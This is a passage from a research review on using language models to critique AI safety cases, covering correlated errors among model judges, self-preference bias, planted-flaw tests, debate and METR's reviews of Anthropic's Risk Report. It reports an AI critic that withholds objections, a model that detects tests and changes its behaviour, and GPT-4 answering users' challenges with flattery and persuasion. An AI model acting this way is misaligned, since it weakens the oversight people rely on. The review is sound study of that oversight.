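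One of the cases, for a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers, claimed that the designers had dealt with overinfusion (too much of the drug) but gave no support. DeepSeek-R1 identified this gap and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini identified it too, but wrongly reported the same gap for underinfusion, which did have evidence. The diagram had labelled both claims "G3", which seems to have caused the error.

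All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims, including ones that the diagram marked as unfinished. With a plain prompt, three of the models flagged labels that broke the rules of the notation, but they sometimes stopped doing so when the prompt included longer, step-by-step instructions. A designer who tells a model exactly what to look for should therefore also run it without those instructions.

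Many of the false alarms concerned documents that the case cited but the models didn't have. A model that sees only the words "calibration report" can't tell whether the report is adequate, and these models tended to flag such reports as problems. The test is as much at fault as the models. The remedy is to supply the report, or to have the model list the evidence it lacks separately from the flaws it finds.

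Each of the four models also gave the safety cases an overall score, and the models agreed about as often as expected by chance. A developer could pick the model that gave the highest score, so specific objections are a better basis for a decision than a score.

All the models in these experiments came out by mid-2025. Newer models would probably make fewer reading errors like Gemini's, but the calibration report would still be necessary.

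### Flaws that depend on outside knowledge

A reader can find some flaws from the argument alone, but finding others requires knowledge of the system. The taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues helps to separate the two. They collected six safety arguments from ten papers and sorted the defeaters into seven kinds. The drone examples below are theirs, and the last column is a judgement about what it would take to find each one.

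| Kind of defeater | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Two one-minute flights supposedly show that the battery can manage eight minutes | The argument |
| Contextual | The pilot miscalculates the flight time | General knowledge to suspect it, the operator's records to know whether it happens |
| Evidence validity | The wind tests didn't include turbulence | The test report |
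| Requirements | The diagnostics were never designed to check the radio | The specification |
| Structural | There is no backup transmitter | The design |
| Adversarial | Somebody jams the signal | General knowledge, plus a view of who might want to |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon fools the obstacle detector | Nothing that anyone has yet |

Gohar and colleagues didn't test models on these categories, so the evidence about which ones models find is indirect. In Yu's experiment, models could spot contradictions and ambiguous claims in the text, but struggled when the answer lay in another document. A model given only the argument will probably do best on logical fallacies and on dangers common to many systems, such as strong wind or a careless pilot. It couldn't determine from the argument alone that this operator's pilots estimate flight times in their heads.

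Giving the model the design and the test reports should help with three more rows of the table. Knowledge of the site and the organisation is harder to supply, because much of it isn't written down. A technician may know that the latch sticks in cold weather but have told nobody. A model could still draw this out by phrasing a doubt about the latch as a question for the technician.

The unforeseen phenomenon in the taxonomy's uncertainty row is almost the same objection as Viger's example of a useless defeater, that there might be "an unconsidered factor somewhere" in the case. It is true of every system, and no evidence could remove it. Engineers can respond with wider safety margins, but a model told to cover all seven kinds will produce a defeater like this for every claim.

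Graydon and Lehman question more broadly whether searching for defeaters adds to a hazard analysis, replaces it or repeats it. Many published defeaters are equipment failures, such as a loss of power, which an engineer would already expect to find in a hazard analysis. Undercutting defeaters are the most likely to be new, because a hazard analysis examines the system, not the reasoning about it. Only two of the 20 published defeaters in Khakzad Shahandashti's fragments were undercutting.

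### Grading defeaters automatically

If models produce too many defeaters for people to read, software might sort the good from the bad. Rohlinger and colleagues tried this with the defeaters that GPT-4 had written for Viger's team. They began by measuring how far two human reviewers agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

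Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the two reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so chance would have produced about 57% agreement, and kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.44. Scores from experts who disagree this much are a poor standard for training software.

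The software turned each defeater into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers on these numbers, mainly using defeaters the reviewers had agreed on, and tested them on defeaters the reviewers had disagreed on. Some versions also used the defeater's similarity to the claim it attacked. Rohlinger and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.84 for their preferred classifier. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses members of a category or puts the wrong items in it.

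The same classifier, however, scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. The combined figure is higher than both individual ones, which suggests that agreeing with either reviewer counted as correct. If so, the classifier had little room for error when one reviewer rated a defeater 1 and the other rated it 2.

The classifier also scored more leniently than the two reviewers. It gave the top score to 92% of the "what" and "why" parts of the test defeaters, while the reviewers gave it to 55% and 68%. Someone who used the classifier to shorten a list of defeaters would still have to read nearly all of them.

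More training data might fix the generous scoring, but it won't let text similarity show whether a defeater is true. "The backup transmitter shares a power supply with the main one" describes a serious flaw only if the drone is wired that way, and the sentence produces the same 768 numbers either way. Such software could weed out defeaters that are vague or attached to no particular claim, and could find near-duplicates, but someone still has to check whether the remaining defeaters are true of the drone.

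### The reviewer's time

The time needed to review a long list of objections depends mostly on how quickly an engineer can reject the bad ones. In Viger's study, the developers confirmed about 43 of the 171 defeaters. If each confirmed defeater takes half an hour to deal with, the 43 take about 21 hours. If an engineer can reject each of the other 128 in two minutes, they add only about four hours, and the exercise looks worthwhile. If she has to look up a document each time and needs 15 minutes, they add 32 hours, and she spends most of her time on objections she ends up rejecting.

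Viger's practitioners found the defeaters clear and easy to review, which favours the lower figure. But they knew their own systems, and an outside reviewer, such as a regulator, would have to look things up more often. GPT-4 also covered only nine fragments of the two cases, so searching the complete arguments could produce a much longer list of defeaters.

A reviewer can also miss a serious objection in a long list. If one of 171 defeaters is serious and the list is in random order, a reviewer with time to read only 40 has a 23% chance of reaching it. Asking the model for fewer defeaters would help only if it could identify the serious one.

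Sorting the list by consequence is a better defence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example, a table of defeaters for a safety case about an advanced AI model. Each entry lists which part of the argument the defeater challenges, whether it is still open and how severe it is. One doubt is that the model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. The table rates this doubt as high severity for the branch that relies on the model being incapable of causing the harm, and as inapplicable to the branches that rely on controls around the model. A reviewer can see at once that the doubt matters only if the case depends on the first branch.

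*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. It also uses a panel of language models to estimate how likely the lowest-level claims are to be true, though it acknowledges that confidence is hard to quantify. Because Yu's four models agreed so little about the quality of a safety case, such estimates are safer for choosing what to read first than for deciding what to skip.

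Engineers can also group defeaters by the work needed to answer them, since answering ten that share a test takes little more work than answering one. For the drone, a single bench test with a known battery could show whether the monitor is calibrated and whether its settings are right.

Graydon and Lehman doubt that any of this will save much effort, because most of the work in a safety case is thinking, and a model can't remove the need for it. Supervising a model's output is also a different task from writing objections, and researchers don't yet know how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the model with a simpler alternative, a checklist of common defeaters. The taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues could serve as one, though they warn that fixed categories may make people less inventive. In a fair trial, researchers would plant known flaws in an unpublished case, give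 one group of engineers the checklist and another the model, and allow both groups the same number of hours.

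## Shared errors when an AI system reviews an argument about AI

A language model that reviews the safety case for an AI system may share the flaw it is supposed to find, because it may be the same model as the one under review, another model from the same company, or a competitor's model trained on much of the same text. A model that reviews a drone's safety case has little in common with the drone, so a badly calibrated battery monitor doesn't make its review less likely to cover calibration.

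Suppose a company wants to show that its new model gives hospital staff safe answers about drug doses. An older version of the model wrote the test questions and graded the answers, and both versions learned the same error about how two drugs interact. The new model recommends the wrong dose, the older one marks the answer correct, and a critic from the same family raises no objection. The answer seems to have passed two checks, but both missed the mistake because the grader and the critic share the error that produced it. When two models tend to make mistakes on the same items, researchers call those mistakes correlated errors.

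Developers do use related models as evaluators. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique of Anthropic's report on one of its models, notes that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

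*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with combining evidence. Suppose ten AI-written studies each provide evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how the model behaves, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading could be about 10%. A reviewer who checks the studies one at a time may not notice that they depend on the same theory.

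A misaligned critic, one with aims its developers didn't intend, might also withhold objections, but correlated errors are a problem even without such aims.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

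Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, models weaker than the grader scored too high, especially related models, because shared mistakes were marked as correct.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested whether models also give higher marks to models that resemble them. The paper's measure of resemblance, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 when models agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

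In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, they exceed chance by 12 of a possible 18 percentage points, so their similarity is 0.67. The full measure, called CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

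Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84). Much of this correlation could arise because capable judges are similar to other capable models, which deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

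Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is worrying because people are likely to rely more on AI reviewers as models improve. However, part of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. If a key is wrong on 3% of questions, those questions make up a small share of a weak model's apparent errors but a large share of a strong model's. Two strong models will often both answer such a question correctly, and this is counted as a shared mistake.

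### Newer models

The pattern holds for models from 2026. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers in 400 pairs. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

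effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For these three models, the number of effective votes is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Five small open models had less correlated errors (0.20) but were right only 66% of the time. Adding them to a panel of six leading models raised the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so a reviewer that makes different mistakes also needs to be good at the task to be useful.

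*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

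Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model misses the same thing. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. This estimate rests on few problems, and errors in the answer key or the marking could account for some of them. Still, adding more models to the panel won't reveal a flaw that no available model can detect.

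### Models that favour their own work

A critic may also be too generous to an argument it wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference.

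Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the author of each answer reduced the average bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a subset of the questions, so hiding authors' names does not remove it. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which rankings were right.

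Some self-preference is justified because strong models often write the best answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference by using questions with checkable answers. Much of the preference matched real differences in quality. But stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. Having models reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful bias.

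Model judges also favour answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024, with no model judging its own answers. Judges from the same family gave an answer between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Familiar wording may be one reason, because judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, word by word, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. It is probably not the only reason, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained even among the outputs that judges found most familiar.

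These judges compared answers, whereas a critic looks for faults in one argument. Telling the critic to object may counteract some of the favouritism, but it can't give the critic knowledge it lacks.

### What a critic's silence is worth

Correlated errors matter most when a critic finds nothing. If it raises an objection, someone can check it, and a real flaw is worth finding whichever model found it. If it raises none, people have nothing to check, so theEvidential value of that result depends on how often the critic would have objected if there had been a flaw.

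Let p be the probability that a safety case has a serious flaw before anyone reviews it. Let d again be the critic's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, here the share of sound cases to which it objects. A critic can be silent in two ways. The case may have a flaw that the critic misses, which has probability p × (1 − d), or the case may be sound and the critic correctly raises no objection, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − f). The chance of a flaw given silence is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

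P(flaw given no objection) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Take 1,000 safety cases, of which 200 have a serious flaw (p = 0.20). A critic that finds 60% of flaws and never raises a false alarm (d = 0.60, f = 0) is silent on 80 of the flawed cases and all 800 sound ones. The chance that a case has a flaw after this critic has said nothing is therefore 80 ÷ 880, or 9.1%. The effect of a second silent critic with the same detection rate depends on how far its blind spots overlap with those of the first:

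| Critics that raised no objection | Flawed cases remaining | Sound cases remaining | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None consulted | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 32 | 800 | 3.8% |
| Two, where the second misses 80% of what the first missed | 64 | 800 | 7.4% |

Treating the two critics as independent when they overlap this much underestimates the remaining risk by about half. Adding more critics doesn't help with flaws that none of them can detect. If no model can detect 50 of the 200 flaws, the chance of a flaw can't fall below 50 ÷ 850, or 5.9%, however many models report no flaw.

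False alarms also make a critic's silence weaker evidence that an argument is sound. If the single critic objects to 30% of sound cases, it stays silent on only 560 of them, and the chance of a flaw after silence is 80 ÷ 640, or 12.5%. If it objects to 60% of sound cases, the same rate as for flawed ones, the chance of a flaw after silence stays at 20%. A critic told to find fault will object to something in almost any long document, so the formula is most useful when applied to one claim at a time.

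### A second review by the same model or another one

Asking the same model to repeat a review adds little. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether models could judge if pieces of chip-design code were correct. Three of the models judged each piece five times, and each gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the pieces. Taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured how much a review by a different model adds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Korean-language pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. A review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors. Of the 94 it missed, another fresh Claude review also missed 86 (91%), while a GPT-5.4 review missed 65 (69%).

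Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of containing a flaw as hard to find as these. Ignoring false alarms, that chance falls to 13.5% after one Claude review that finds no flaw. It falls to 12.5% if a second Claude review also finds none, or to 9.8% if the second review is by GPT-5.4 instead and finds none.

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it reviewed better than Claude, rather than because it was a different model. It found 64 errors on its own, and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors in the documents available for that comparison. One review by each model found 82, which was not significantly more. The three Claude runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Software counted the matches partly by looking for Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 reviews in the first Claude run were in English, so the software may have undercounted what Claude found. The experiment gives a good reason to try a second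 capable model, but it doesn't show that the two models' errors would be independent.

### Planting flaws to measure the detection rate

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of d. To estimate it, experts can take an unpublished case that they believe is sound, plant one known flaw in each of several copies, and give the copies to the critic. The share of planted flaws that the critic finds estimates d, and the share of unaltered cases or claims to which it wrongly objects estimates f. If a second critic reviews the same copies, the experts can also count the flaws that both critics miss.

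A small test gives only a rough estimate of d. If a critic finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With p = 0.20 and no false alarms, the chance that an argument has a flaw when the critic reports none could be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The estimate of overlap would be even less certain, because it would depend on only the eight flaws the first critic missed.

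The flaws should also threaten the conclusion. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of error-finding in scientific papers, uses a model to pick out a paper's main claims and then change the text so that a conceptual error undermines one of them, while the passage still reads coherently. A model could, for example, do the same to a safety case by removing the only test that covers tired or hurried users but leaving the claim that the system is safe for night shifts.

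Testers should score a critic's reasons as well as its verdicts, because it can reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. If a test counts every rejection as a success, a critic that objects to everything will have a perfect detection rate. Testers should also confirm that each planted flaw really is one. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "faulty" designs failed only because of quirks in the simulator, and these six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

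Even a careful test will probably overestimate d, because planted flaws tend to be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs (1.8%) but 28 of 504 real ones (5.6%). For the same p and f, the risk remaining after a reviewer reports no flaw would therefore be about three times the estimate based on planted bugs. A planted bug may change a single symbol, whereas most of the real bugs came from other language models and were in code that looked right throughout. A flaw in a safety case drafted by a model could be similarly hard to find.

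*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same difference in scientific papers. Every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a model had inserted. Inserted text may stand out because it sounds unnatural. *FLAWS* makes the test easier in another way, by requiring every error to be detectable from the text alone. Many gaps in a safety case can be found only by reading the test report or visiting the site.

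A more realistic test would give the critic early drafts of a company's safety cases, written before reviewers or accidents revealed their flaws. The drafts would have to be absent from the critic's training data. The test would also leave out flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which are the ones that human reviewers and models are most likely to both miss.

### Human reviewers and other ways to reduce the overlap

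Human reviewers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether. Despite a lack of evidence, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that this substance carried light waves, so a panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably not have objected to it. Human reviewers may also overlook mistakes that no person would make. For example, an AI agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could infer the test's purpose from the filename.

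Human errors seem to overlap less than models' errors, though the comparisons are imperfect. In Kohli's study, the formula gave 4.0–5.8 effective votes for human annotators and 2.2–2.5 for the nine models. But the study treated whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the right answer, so a mistake most of them shared counted as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research, so the people may have been forecasting different kinds of events.

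For a safety case, the useful comparison is between human reviewers alone and human reviewers with a model. Even a model whose errors partly overlap with the reviewers' can find something they missed, as GPT-4 apparently did in Viger's study of defeaters. A model that costs little to run and lowers the chance of an undetected flaw from 20% to 9% is worth having. The danger is that people will treat five models that find no flaws as five independent reviewers and hire fewer experts.

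Using models from different families may reduce the overlap in their errors, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of AI judges to check product labels and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Chen found smaller gaps, such as 0.53 against 0.46. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between families on estimation problems. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies had about the same error correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models (0.40). A company should therefore use planted flaws to measure how much its own critics' errors overlap, even when the critics come from different developers.

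A reviewer from another model family can also raise false alarms of its own. When Song sorted the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models by keyword, about 9% seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that some tool or feature didn't exist. A reviewer with access to current documentation could check this before objecting.

Giving the critic different evidence may help more than using a different model, because the evidence doesn't depend on any model's training data. In the drug-dose example, a model from another company might have learned the same mistaken belief about the two drugs. It can still find the error if it can open the graded answers and compare each dose with a reference table that pharmacists maintain. A human pharmacist could do the same with a sample of the answers, and could also consider whether the test questions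 resemble the ones nurses ask.

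## How people judge AI-written arguments about AI safety

A pharmacist can check a dose against a reference table, regardless of who argued for it more convincingly. Many disputes about an AI system can't be settled this way. One model may generate the objection that the test questions leave out patients with failing kidneys, and another may generate the reply that the wards rarely treat such patients. A manager who can't check either statement has to decide which argument to believe, so the objection helps only if she can tell good objections from bad ones.

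### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for different answers to the same question and attack each other's claims, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers could then use the verdicts to train the models. The proposal depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best way to win.

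In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Recchia and colleagues describe later experiments, by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, in which human judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan's team also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

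Stronger consultants did this harm because the researchers had assigned them the wrong answer half the time. Someone who always believed such a consultant would score 50%, which is easy to beat. A model that picks its own answer might be right 75% of the time, and judges who scored 70% after a debate would then have done better by copying the model's answer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its side and used weaker models as judges, and other methods could not reliably beat it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method gave human judges an advantage over a leading model that chose its own answer.

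Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that the strongest alternative to debate was a pair of consultants who each argued for one answer and never replied to each other. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from judges seeing both cases, with or without rebuttals.

### Swaying the verdict

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can win a debate for a side that the evidence doesn't support. They had models write 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each side set out some facts, made its accusation and then answered its opponent. The 369 participants each read one debate, without the original story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the culprit.

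Four debates were plain. In the other 64, one side used one of these devices:

- Anchoring here uses any information that comes first, not just a number.
- Fallacies are errors of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon is technical or legal-sounding language that adds no substance.
- Length means a longer argument, with an additional supporting reason.

On average, the devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when it used a device and 50% when its opponent did, and the 8.6 points are about half the gap. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and the experiment was too small to show whether any device worked better than the others.

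The average jargon-filled argument would probably move people less than this. Liu and colleagues had six models judge every manipulated debate and kept a debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. They rewrote each of the others until it passed. A debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, though, because training would reinforce whatever swayed the judge. Liu and colleagues told their models to use the devices, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would teach models to use them unprompted.

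Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent never pointed out the new fallacy. The experiment shows that people can fall for a bad argument when the reply doesn't address its flaw. They might do better if the opponent named the fallacy, as opponents in a debate are supposed to do. People swayed by the longer argument weren't necessarily mistaken, since it contained an extra reason.

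After giving their verdicts, only 30% of people who had read a manipulated debate could identify the manipulated side. Those who identified it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. Recognising the manipulation may have protected them, but people who had already rejected an argument may also have been quicker to call it biased.

People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues used two stories for one order and two different stories for the other, so the difference may be because one pair was harder. Overall, people were right only about half the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

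Of those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been more careful readers. Still, it would take little effort to put every objection to a safety case into the same short form before the decision makers see it. The form would state what is wrong, where, and which document shows it, which would remove most of the jargon and the differences in length. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could also assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before giving a verdict, but researchers have not yet tested this in AI debates.

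### Checking an answer and becoming surer of it

Reviewers can also research an argument they doubt. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each, over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, people gave a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research into its answer.

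The group with guidance got 73% of the questions right and the group without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 itself got 75%, so copying its answers would have worked as well as the roughly 16 hours of research each person did.

People moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But after their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. Many took the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and considered being 100% sure of a wrong answer. Failing to find a contradiction is strong evidence for an answer only if the searcher would probably have found one had the answer been wrong, and a freelancer with 20 minutes and no training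 in surgery might well miss it.

GPT-4's guidance didn't make up for this. For the 12 answers GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People with the guidance moved just as far towards wrong answers as people without it, and less far towards right ones. A newer model would probably write better research questions, but its wrong answers might be harder to disprove.

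The same paper casts doubt on a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people working with a chatbot beat both people and chatbots working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the study's factual questions and found that people who got the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. People may have answered what they already knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose somebody knows 20% of the answers for certain and copies the rest from a model that is right 70% of the time. She scores 76%, better than the model's 70%, without judging any arguments. If the model also knew the answers she knows, she would do no better than the model.

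### When seeing both sides helped

Opposing arguments look much more useful in other recent experiments. In Sekwenz and colleagues' trial on reporting illegal posts, people who saw arguments for and against several legal provisions did far better when the AI was wrong than people who saw a single suggestion. In the first of Recchia's studies, arguments for both answers also helped people when the model was wrong. Neither experiment included rebuttals, so they test the basic idea of debate and not the full procedure.

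How often the AI was wrong explains part of the difference. Each participant in Sekwenz's trial handled one post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong, so blind trust was a poor strategy, as it was in the tests by Michael and Khan. In Recchia's studies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right three times out of four, which left less room to improve on blind trust.

Participants in Sekwenz's trial could also compare each argument with the post itself. Liu's judges hadn't read the story and had only the debaters' versions of it, and the freelancers in Recchia's second study never saw an argument for the other answer. Reviewers of a safety case will probably do best when they have arguments for each side and can read the evidence that both sides cite. If they can't read it, their position is closer to that of Liu's judges, and the better-written side has an advantage it may not deserve.

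### Arguing with the model

Some reviewers will question the model directly, which can lead it to argue more forcefully instead of reconsidering. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in which an AI responded this way when they challenged its analysis.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* gives more detail on 72 of the firm's consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. They were choosing which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When a consultant first challenged a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Replies to further questions used a wider mix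 of claims about GPT-4's credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

Naveed and Fain measured what looks like the opposite behavior, sycophancy, in which a simulated user could push GPT-5.4-mini off correct answers. Their simulated user kept proposing a different answer, though, while many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its own, and models usually supply justifications when asked. Walsh doesn't say how often the persuasion led someone to accept a wrong recommendation, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

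Researchers have advised people to check facts outside the chat and have a separate "judge agent" criticise the output. For a safety case, that means the model that wrote an argument should not also judge whether it is sound. A separate critic should be less biased towards the argument, although a closely related model may miss the same flaws.

### A real review

In autumn 2026 people had to judge a real argument about AI safety, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report is organised much like a safety case, with numbered claims and subclaims. Its section on misalignment begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

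METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its response in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

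The outside reviewers' reason for agreeing with Anthropic that the risk is low matters as much as the agreement itself, and a headline that reported only the agreement would leave it out. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models are limited, the verdict no longer holds once they improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during publication. However, their review was fairly light, and they relied entirely on the report without inspecting the monitoring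 themselves.

METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. Even with all the evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of it.

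### What the public text can't reveal

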